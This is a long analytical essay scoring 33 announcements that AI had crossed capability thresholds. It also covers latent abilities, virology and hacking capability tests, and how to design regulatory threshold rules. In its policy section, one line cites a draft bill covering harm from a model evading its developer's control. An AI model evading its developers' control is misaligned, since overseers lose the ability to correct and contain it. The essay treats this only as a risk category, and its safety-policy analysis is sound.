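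A survey with questions fixed in advance gives a milder picture. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too high on a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on the hacking test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). Many respondents had expected developers to withhold high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Developers published them anyway, which is modest evidence against widespread concealment.

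People who follow AI closely can predict next year's benchmark scores fairly well. Their large errors are in forecasts over longer periods and forecasts about problems that AI hadn't begun to solve, and those are the places to search for unannounced crossings.

### Abilities found after release

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The model was notoriously bad at arithmetic word problems. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that large language models did much better on these problems if the prompt contained a few examples with the steps written out. That May, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised a later GPT-3 model's score on one set of school problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

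This case is the standard proof that a model can have an ability for years before anyone finds it, but the usual figures overstate the delay. The model that scored 78.7% had come out only about two months earlier. The same phrase raised the original GPT-3 from roughly 3% to 20%, so the hidden ability in the 2020 model was real but modest. It also wasn't entirely hidden, because in July 2020 players of *AI Dungeon*, a text game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that characters got sums right more often when asked to explain each step. The technique became a standard research result about 18 months after the players posted their findings online.

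In December 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch, such as better prompts, software tools and picking the best of several answers. They converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods matched more than a fivefold increase in computation, and some more than a twentyfold one. If developers quadruple their training computation every year, a fivefold increase corresponds to about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold one to about 26. They ran no experiments of their own, and because they studied methods that had worked, a typical attempt probably adds less.

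A more recent estimate comes from programs that forecast world events. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that the underlying models improve by about 0.9 points a month, and that good surrounding software adds about eight points, or around nine months of progress. A developer that tests a model with poor software could therefore notice a crossed threshold most of a year late. But a higher score under better test conditions does not always reveal a missed threshold. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, and the model still scored below the average human tester.

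Ordinary users make some of these discoveries. Nature reports that in 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and hasn't yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists. The ability was already available in a public product. One success doesn't show how reliable the ability was, though, and nobody knows how many people had tried the same problem and failed.

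### An outside test and the official ratings

In April 2025 a group that included the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions describe problems that arise in virus laboratories, often with a photograph, and ask which of several statements are correct. A partly correct selection scores nothing. Expert virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

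OpenAI had released o3 less than a week earlier and rated it below High in biology. The outside test came a month before Anthropic made its precautionary declaration about Claude Opus 4 and nearly three months before OpenAI made one about ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI may still have rated o3 correctly. The High level requires a model to give novices meaningful help, while the test measures whether a model can say what a specialist would do. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices who used language models. OpenAI was also aware of the danger, having said in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help.

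The narrower threshold, outscoring the average expert on this test, is a better example of late recognition. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, above the experts' average, and the October version scored 33.6%. With 322 questions, the 95% interval for the June score is about 22% to 32%, so that result might be luck, but the October one almost certainly isn't. Models had therefore passed the average expert six to ten months before anyone published a test that could show it.

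Specialists did not expect this so soon. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the test, and the typical answer was after 2030. SecureBio later found that o3 had done it in April 2025. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating to High during 2025. People who don't expect AI to cross a threshold for five years have little reason to pay for a test of it now.

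### Results that developers already had

Sometimes a developer knows that a threshold has been crossed before the public does. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until its paper appeared in late January 2016, so public forecasts made in December of when a program would first beat a professional were about something that had already happened.

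Other delays were longer. GPT-4 existed for about seven months before its launch. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a forecaster says they stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score "many months before the public". Part of the error in that year's forecasts may therefore have come from forecasters not knowing about existing results. When DeepMind announced its coding system AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it disclosed that a scheduling method found by the system had been helping to run Google's data centres for more than a year.

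Companies have ordinary reasons to delay announcements, such as checking results, securing systems, writing papers and keeping ideas from competitors. But these delays make the public dates for crossing thresholds systematically too late. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the Riemann proof came from an unreleased Anthropic model. Outsiders know when the proof appeared, but not when a model first became capable of finding it.

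### Denials that failed

A confident denial is the opposite of a threshold announcement, and readers can score it in the same way.

In the most famous denial, a December 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He mocked early programs by recalling that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 the MIT program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself, and AI researchers gleefully treated this as a refutation. His claim was roughly true of programs in 1965, but if it meant that computers couldn't play decent chess, it was wrong within two years.

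Dreyfus was partly to blame for the broad reading. Muehlhauser finds that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. Muehlhauser still judges Dreyfus's criticisms of those methods largely correct, and notes that AI researchers often misrepresented them when replying.

In a more recent denial, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said in June 2025 that AI was still "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the Millennium problems. That may have been a fair description of the models he could use, but as a prediction it held for only 15 months. LEAP reports that one of its experts cited the remark when forecasting, so a denial by someone in authority can directly influence other people's expectations.

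Some claims that AI can't do something are out of date by the time they are published. CITP, a Princeton research centre, published *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between two prominent critics of AI claims. It includes an editorial note conceding that a newer way of generating images no longer has one of the faults they discuss. They add, reasonably, that their wider point about missing context doesn't depend on that fault.

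### Whether understating AI does harm

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that language researchers often made AI look weaker than it was, and that this did damage. For example, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the SQuAD reading test in 2017, and an award-winning 2020 paper cited the weakness this exposed as a fact about "current deep learning systems". By then newer models did much better on the altered test, with scores on one version rising from 39 to 69. The weakness had shrunk but not disappeared, since the model that scored 69 scored 89 without the added sentences.

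The delay was common. Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models and found that the typical paper studied a model almost three years old. At a second conference that year, the gap was about two years. A reader of these papers would compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones, and might conclude that the successes weren't real. Some delay is unavoidable because careful analysis takes time, but researchers could often have run the same analysis on a newer model with little extra work. On one test of common sense, the model that most of these researchers studied scored slightly below chance, while a newer one scored 96%.

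Bowman argues that if researchers say a harmful system doesn't work, companies that can see it working will stop listening to them. Researchers who worry about the system may be tempted to say this in the hope that companies will stop using it, but those companies will then also ignore their correct warnings that it discriminates. Understating present ability also leaves governments and scientists less time to prepare for what comes next.

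One objection is that exaggeration is more common. Companies profit from it and journalists like it, while few people earn money by saying that a product is less impressive than it looks. Bowman accepts that hype is real and harmful, and cites Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation as an especially clear case. More recently, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that a 2026 summary of a forecasting survey left out the caveats in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but this kind of omission is familiar.

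The reply is probably right about frequency, but it doesn't answer Bowman's point about harm. Critics want to test an exaggerated claim, and customers find out when the product fails, but an unnoticed ability gets no such scrutiny. Failures to notice an ability can therefore last longer, even if they are rare, and they matter most where the ability is dangerous.

### Why these cases stay out of the count

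Adding these cases to the 33 announcements would distort the count, because most have no announcement to score and a search for late recognition will find late cases. Jonathan Schaeffer's list of checkers "nonsense" had the opposite bias, because it contained only false statements. A count of failed denials would also be biased, since nobody collects the denials that turned out to be right.

At least a few abilities existed for more than six months before the public learned of them, including the virology result (if the June 2024 score wasn't luck), GPT-4's general ability and AlphaEvolve's scheduling method. The true number is very probably higher, because researchers are very unlikely to have found every case. They look for abilities that have names and tests, and even then a better prompt might bring out something they missed. Developers also don't publish all their internal results, and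 some old models are no longer available. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 in January 2024, so outsiders can't use 2026 methods to find out what else it could have done.

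## Counting the results: how often announcements were premature, late or accurate

Of the 33 announcements, 29 were literally accurate. Only two were accurate as an ordinary reader would have understood them: those of AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016 and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 2026.

The table lists all 33 announcements by date. The lags are for the broad reading. "Open" means that nobody has shown that AI has reached the level, and the figure beside it is the time elapsed up to December 2026.

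| Year | Claim | Evidence | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: machines think | General intelligence | Late (+15 months) | Premature | Open after 69 years |
| 1958 | US Navy: a machine learns by doing | General intelligence | Accurate | Premature | Open after 68 years |
| 1962 | IBM: program beats a checkers champion | Contest | Accurate | Premature | −32 to −34 years |
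| 1966 | MIT: ELIZA passes for a person | Contest | Accurate | Premature | −58 to −59 years |
| 1979 | Carnegie Mellon: program beats the backgammon champion | Contest | Accurate | Premature | −12 to −20 years |
| 1997 | IBM: Deep Blue beats the chess champion | Contest | Accurate | Unresolved | |
| 2014 | University of Reading: Goostman passes the Turing test | Contest | Accurate | Premature | −10 to −11 years |
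| 2015 | Microsoft: beats people at labelling photographs | Human parity | Accurate | Premature | −5 to −7 years |
| 2016 | DeepMind: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Contest | Accurate | Accurate | About 0 |
| 2016 | Microsoft: transcribes speech as well as people | Human parity | Accurate | Premature | Open after 10 years |
| 2017 | Carnegie Mellon: Libratus beats poker professionals | Contest | Accurate | Premature | −2½ years |
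| 2017 | Stanford: CheXNet beats radiologists | Human parity | Accurate | Premature | Open after 9 years |
| 2018 | Alibaba: reads better than people | Human parity | Accurate | Premature | Open after 8.9 years |
| 2018 | Microsoft: translates as well as people | Human parity | Accurate | Premature | Open after 8.7 years |
| 2019 | DeepMind: AlphaStar beats StarCraft II professionals | Contest | Accurate | Premature | Open after 7.9 years |
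| 2019 | OpenAI: GPT-2 is too dangerous to publish | Danger | Accurate | Premature | Open after 7.8 years |
| 2020 | DeepMind: AlphaFold solves protein folding | Discovery | Accurate | Premature | Open after 6 years |
| 2021 | Microsoft: beats people on SuperGLUE | Human parity | Accurate | Unresolved | |
| 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4 in top 10% on the bar exam | Test score | Accurate | Premature | Open after 3.7 years |
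| 2023 | Microsoft: GPT-4 shows "sparks" of AGI | General intelligence | Late (+7 months) | Premature | Open after 3.7 years |
| 2024 | OpenAI: o3 scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | Test score | Accurate | Premature | Up to −20 months |
| 2024 | OpenAI: o3 solves a quarter of FrontierMath | Test score | Accurate | Premature | −1 to −11 months |
| 2025 | UC San Diego: GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test | Contest | Accurate | Unresolved | |
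| 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 may help make weapons | Danger | Accurate | Unresolved | |
| 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent may help make bioweapons | Danger | Accurate | Unresolved | |
| 2025 | OpenAI and DeepMind: Olympiad gold | Discovery | Accurate | Premature | −12 months |
| 2025 | OpenAI staff: GPT-5 solves ten Erdős problems | Discovery | Premature | Premature | −6 to −11 weeks |
| 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview is a skilled hacker | Danger | Accurate | Unresolved | |
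| 2026 | OpenAI: Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Test score | Accurate | Unresolved | |
| 2026 | OpenAI: Astra is "critical" in cybersecurity | Danger | Accurate | Unresolved | |
| 2026 | Brockman and Huang: AGI is here | General intelligence | Unresolved | Unresolved | |
| 2026 | OpenAI: Navier–Stokes problem solved | Discovery | Accurate | Accurate | +3 days |
| 2026 | Anthropic: AI finds CRISPR-like enzymes | Discovery | Accurate | Unresolved | |

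### How much 33 cases can show

The counts below come with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Verdict | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Premature | 1, or 3% (1–15%) | 21, or 64% (47–78%) |
| Accurate | 29, or 88% (73–95%) | 2, or 6% (2–20%) |
| Late | 2, or 6% (2–20%) | 0 (0–10%) |
| Unresolved | 1, or 3% (1–15%) | 10, or 30% (17–47%) |

These are Wilson intervals. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the endpoints are [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96. Each interval contains the true shares that are reasonably compatible with the observed count, and it always stays between 0% and 100%.

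With so few cases, the intervals are wide. A share of one third, or 11 announcements out of 33, has an interval of about 20% to 50%. On the broad reading, 64% of announcements were premature, but the interval starts below 50%, so the sample does not quite establish that most prominent announcements are premature in that sense.

The true uncertainty is even larger, because the formula assumes the cases are independent random draws. OpenAI made 11 of the 33 announcements, alone or with others, and three are about the same model, Astra. The selection also favours bold claims and under-represents late ones, so the absence of late verdicts on the broad reading is weak evidence about announcements in general.

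The gap between the two readings is much too large to be chance. Of the 29 announcements that were literally true, 18 were premature on the broad reading. Announcers seldom got the result itself wrong. Most errors came from a headline or title that led people to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Differences by evidence, announcer and period

| Group | Cases | Narrow accurate | Broad premature | Broad accurate | Broad unresolved | Share premature (95% interval) |
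|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 67% (35–88%) |
| Human parity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% (44–97%) |
| Test scores | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 75% (30–95%) |
| Discoveries | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% (23–88%) |
| General intelligence | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 75% (30–95%) |
| Danger | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20% (4–62%) |
| Companies | 25 | 22 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 56% (37–73%) |
| University researchers | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 86% (49–97%) |
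| Government | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% (21–100%) |
| Before 2012 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% (44–97%) |
| 2012 to 2022 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 83% (55–95%) |
| Since 2023 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 40% (20–64%) |

Among declarations of danger, one was judged premature and four are unresolved. This reflects how hard such declarations are to check, and doesn't show that developers judge danger better than they judge translation. The other five kinds of evidence have premature shares between 60% and 83%, with intervals that overlap too much to rank them.

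University researchers have a higher premature share than companies, but the difference could be due to chance. If the premature verdicts had fallen at random among these 32 announcements, at least six of the universities' seven would have been premature about 16% of the time. Five danger declarations also pull the companies' share down, but four of them are still unresolved. No outside evaluator made any of the 33 announcements on its own, so we can't test whether evaluators announce crossings too late.

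The share of announcements that were premature fell from 83% before 2023 to 40% since then, but announcers did not become more careful. The share fell because the number of unresolved announcements rose from 2 of 18 to 8 of 15. Among those with a settled verdict, 15 of 16 were premature before 2023 and 6 of 7 since then. Some of the eight unresolved announcements will get a verdict as evidence accumulates.

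The earliest period has only six announcements in 55 years, and none between 1979 and 1997. That gap includes the boom in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful expert systems. He quotes an estimate that one of them, R1, was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million a year by 1986. An announcement that R1 could configure computer orders might well have scored as accurate on both readings. Leaving out such modest successes probably makes the early record look worse than it was.

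### How long premature claims took to come true

Ten of the 21 premature claims have since come true. They were early by a median of about 4 years, and by anywhere from 6 weeks to 59 years, using the midpoint wherever the table gives a range.

That median is too short because it leaves out the 11 claims that are still open, including the two oldest. A claim made 69 years ago that still hasn't come true has a lag of at least 69 years. If all 11 open claims came true today, the median lag for the 21 claims would be about eight years.

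The usual way to handle such incomplete observations is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each open claim for as long as anyone has been able to watch it:

1. Five claims came true within two and a half years, which left 16 of 21, or 76%, open.
2. At six years, one of the 14 claims still under observation came true. The share open fell to 13/14 of 76%, or 71%.
3. At ten and a half years, one of the remaining six came true, which left 59%.
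4. At 16 years, one of the remaining five came true, which left 47%.

By this estimate, a premature claim takes a median of 16 years to come true, four times the median for finished cases alone. The last step of the estimate depends entirely on claims made before 1980, so 16 years is a poor guide to how long a claim made today will take. The estimate also assumes that the open claims are still unfulfilled, but some may have come true without anyone running the test. For example, later models may have reached the top 10% on the bar exam.

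The wait for claims to come true seems to have shortened. Among those that did, the median wait was 33 years for claims made before 2012, six years for those made from 2012 to 2022 and about eight months for those made since 2023. Much of that drop occurs because recent claims have not had time for long waits. A claim made in December 2024, for example, cannot yet have taken three years to come true.

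The comparison is fairer if every claim has two years to come true. None of the 15 premature claims made before 2023 came true within two years, but four of the six made since then did. If the date of a claim made no difference, the chance of all four being recent would be about 0.25%. Even if all ten unresolved claims proved premature and took longer than two years to come true, the chance would be only about 3%.

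The wait has shortened partly because the claims have changed. The four that came true quickly were about puzzles, competition problems and open questions in mathematics, where one better model can settle the matter. The two recent claims still open, on legal ability and general intelligence, are closer in breadth to Simon's claim about thinking machines. The record therefore supports a shorter wait for claims about well-defined problems but offers little evidence about broader ones.

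One premature announcement outside the 33 preceded the real achievement by ten days, a shorter lag than any in the table. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself and no person had solved before. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had solved the problem in 1977. By 4 January Barreto and Liam Price had solved problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro.

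### Recounting under other assumptions

Several verdicts depend on judgements that reasonable people could dispute. The table shows how changing those judgements affects the share of announcements counted as premature on the broad reading.

| Recount | Premature | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts as given | 21 of 33 | 64% (47–78%) |
| Doubtful verdicts moved in the announcers' favour | 17 of 33 | 52% (35–67%) |
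| Doubtful verdicts moved against the announcers | 25 of 33 | 76% (59–87%) |
| Five famous failures removed | 16 of 28 | 57% (39–73%) |
| Announcements up to a year early accepted | 17 or 18 of 33 | 52–55% (35–70%) |
| Unresolved cases left out | 21 of 23 | 91% (73–98%) |

In the recount that favours the announcers, the Libratus claim becomes accurate because "poker" is taken to mean the two-player game. The claim about Microsoft's speech system becomes accurate because only calls between strangers count, and the AlphaFold claim does because it is taken to cover the shapes of most single proteins. The GPT-2 claim becomes unresolved, since harm from fake text is hard to trace. The Deep Blue claim moves from unresolved to accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives that change some support by listing Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance.

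The recount against the announcers changes four verdicts to premature and leaves none accurate. The Deep Blue announcement becomes premature on the assumption that the machine was no stronger than the chess programs of 2003. Brockman and Huang's declaration becomes premature if it is judged by OpenAI's charter. The AlphaGo announcement becomes premature if "better than people" means that no person could ever beat such a program, and the Navier–Stokes announcement does if only the version without an outside force counts.

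The five famous failures are Simon and Newell's thinking machines, the Navy's perceptron, Eugene Goostman, GPT-2 and the ten Erdős problems. Removing them lowers the share of premature announcements by only seven percentage points. Bringing that share below half would require removing ten premature cases.

Premature verdicts are the majority in every recount, though several of the intervals extend below half. The low number of accurate verdicts is a firmer result. Even if the doubtful verdicts were decided in the announcers' favor and every unresolved case proved accurate, only 16 of the 33 broad claims would be right.

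Changing the six-month margin has little effect. A three-month margin would not reclassify any announcement whose lag is known, because none of those counted as accurate has a lag between three and six months. A 12-month margin would change the "sparks" paper from late to accurate and leave Simon and Newell's talk, at 15 months, as the only late case.

The choice of crossing date matters more. The lag for the "sparks" paper is measured from the end of GPT-4's training, while the lag for the bar exam result, announced eight days earlier, is measured from the test. Dating both from the end of training would make the exam claim late too. The UC San Diego claim would also be late if the narrow reading covered any language model, not just GPT-4.5. With both changes, the narrow reading would give four late announcements instead of two, and 27 accurate ones instead of 29.

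### Earlier reviews counted something else

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known review of statements about AI's progress. It uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and reduces each of the 95 to a single year. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala's data cannot yield an accuracy rate comparable to the one here. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so none of the predictions they collected could have come true yet. Fifteen were overdue, and the rest were still pending. Armstrong and Sotala could still measure how much the forecasters disagreed and how far ahead they looked.

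Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and some forecasters appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

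They also compared the overdue predictions with the whole set and found the two alike. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this doesn't compare old predictions with new ones. Predictions with short deadlines become overdue first, much as claims with short lags come true first in the table above.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later cleaned the same data, removing duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. It then compared people who had volunteered a prediction in public with similar people who had answered surveys. The surveys tended to give dates about a decade later, although about half of them showed no clear difference. People who make prominent announcements are also volunteering their views, so the 33 announcements are probably bolder than what the same researchers would have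 said if asked.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which covered 32 milestones, and judged that the researchers' expectations were about right overall. A high proportion of announcements could still have been premature, because most of the people surveyed never announced anything.

Muehlhauser's history also covers forecasts, and one example shows why their wording needs checking before anyone scores them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a colleague accused the reporter of inventing quotations. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list from August 2026, still includes Minsky, but notes that he disputed the quotation. All but one of the list's 23 forecasters were too optimistic, but the list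 contains only failures, as do Schaeffer's checkers quotations.

A tally is more useful when it includes successes as well as failures. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its editors say the misses have more to do with timing than direction. They grade themselves, but they publish a reason for each verdict. Such records are rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), identifies the shortage of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field.

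The closest existing count of announcements comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is a systematic review of studies that compared deep-learning programs with doctors at interpreting medical images. It found 81 non-randomised studies, 61 of which stated in the abstract that the program was at least as good as the doctors. The typical study used only four experts for comparison, as the CheXNet study did, and 58 of the 81 had a high risk of bias. Only six had tested the program in a real clinical setting.

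This review selected claims through a systematic search, not by fame. It doesn't give a rate of premature claims, though, because a study with a high risk of bias can still reach the right answer. One program, which diagnoses cataracts in children, was tested in a randomised trial. It had been 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomised test. In the trial, held in ordinary eye clinics, it was 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

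## Designing warning signals and rules that act on a threshold

Only two of the 33 announcements were accurate as an ordinary reader would have understood them, so a law or company policy that took effect whenever somebody announced that AI had crossed a threshold would rely on a poor signal. Anyone writing a threshold rule has to choose a better signal and decide how strong it must be, who reports it, what action the rule requires, and how to change or lift the rule later.

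### What to measure

Computing power is the easiest signal to measure. A developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will take before it starts, and the count doesn't depend on the choice of prompts or judges. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

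The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do, and it gets poorer with time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after about 25 months a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using a tenth of the computing, and SB 53 would not cover the new model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its legal duties, depends on the computing thresholds in law, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not.

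Tests of ability measure something closer to the danger but give less definite answers. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress is twice as fast as before, with automation as a plausible cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Although METR had inside data, its interval extends well below and well above a doubling.

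A rule can also refer directly to harm. In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, backed by penalties tied to global revenue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft bill that followed in October would let the US government block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same figures.

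A limit on harm, such as deaths, is closer to what people care about than a limit on arithmetic operations, but nobody can measure deaths in advance. An evaluator would have to estimate them from the model's abilities, the number of likely attackers and the strength of the safeguards. This estimate requires all the evidence needed for an ability threshold, plus some guesswork.

| Rule | Signal | Who decides that the signal has appeared | What follows |
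|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training | The developer, which notifies the Commission | Risk testing, incident reports, security |
| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | The developer | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical ability | OpenAI's leaders | Safeguards before release, or already during development |
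| Anthropic's policy | Descriptions of dangerous abilities | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | Published risk analysis, some fixed safeguards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt | A federal judge | The government blocks the release |

The crudest signals in the table lead mainly to testing and paperwork, and the most drastic action needs a judge. This is sensible because a mistaken demand for paperwork does little harm.

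Whoever sets an ability threshold must also decide whether to name the tests beforehand. Anthropic stopped doing so in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or set off an alarm too soon, and because its best tests kept changing. Both reasons are good, but the history of checkers shows how easily people adjust a standard once they know the result, and Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much results can depend on the surrounding software. A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed test, with its software and effort level written down, for the first alarm and a wider review for the final rating.

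### How sure to be before acting

Acting on a crossing that hasn't happened wastes money and delays useful products. Call that cost C<sub>false</sub>. Failing to act on a real crossing allows harm that safeguards would have prevented. Call that harm, minus the price of the safeguards, C<sub>miss</sub>. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the best cut-off follows in four steps:

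1. Acting is a mistake only if there was no crossing, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>false</sub>.
2. Waiting is a mistake only if there was a crossing, so its expected cost is *p* × C<sub>miss</sub>.
3. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × C<sub>miss</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*) × C<sub>false</sub>.
4. Solving for *p* gives the rule: act when *p* is greater than C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

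If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability is 1/11, or about 9%. The same formula gives about 1% for the earlier example of $50 million safeguards against $5 billion of harm.

A test changes *p*. Suppose that 10% of new models have crossed a threshold, and that a test catches 90% of crossings but also raises an alarm for 20% of the models that haven't crossed. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

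| Test result | Crossed | Not crossed | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Clear | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

With a 9% cut-off, the developer should act after an alarm, even though two thirds of alarms are false. It should not act after a clear result.

Before testing, each model has a 10% chance of having crossed the capability threshold, which is just above the cut-off for restricting it. Without the test, a careful developer would have to restrict all 1,000 models, so testing helps mainly by letting 730 of them go unrestricted. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, restricting every model causes 900 units of harm, restricting none causes 1,000, and following the test causes 280.

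The test still clears one dangerous model for every 72 harmless ones, so even a clear result isn't reassuring enough if a miss does more than 72 times as much harm as a false alarm. For catastrophic risks, the ratio could easily be that high. If a test is saturated and raises an alarm for every model, the chance of a crossing after an alarm stays at 10%, and the developer has learned nothing.

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

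### How early to act

Models improve while people build safeguards. If ability doubles every *d* months and safeguards take *L* months to build, ability grows by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> in that time. Work on safeguards therefore has to start by the time ability reaches 2<sup>−*L*/*d*</sup> of the danger level. If ability doubles every four months and safeguards take six months, that is 2<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 35%, of the danger level.

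A doubling time of four months is close to a measured rate. METR tracks how long a task can be, in terms of the time it takes a person, before AI models complete it only half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of this length since 2023 at 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, which moves the starting point for work on safeguards to 38% of the danger level. If the danger level were a task that takes a person 20 hours, that work would have to begin when models could do tasks of about seven and a half hours.

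The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Case | Ability doubles every | Time needed | Start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 4 months | 6 months | 35% |
| METR's current estimate | 4.3 months | 6 months | 38% |
| METR's estimate from its older set of tasks | 5.4 months | 6 months | 46% |
| Progress at twice METR's current rate | 2.1 months | 6 months | 14% |
| METR's current estimate, with three months between tests | 4.3 months | 9 months | 23% |
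| METR's current estimate, with safeguards that take two years | 4.3 months | 24 months | 2% |

The time between tests matters because a model may cross the threshold the day after a test, and this may go unnoticed until the next one. Measurements by outside groups can take even longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may publish nothing for some time after a model's release or skip the model altogether.

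The last row applies to the hardest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the best-funded governments. Any system near the danger level passed 2% of that level long ago, so a threshold can't usefully trigger this work. Developers have to start it on a fixed date instead.

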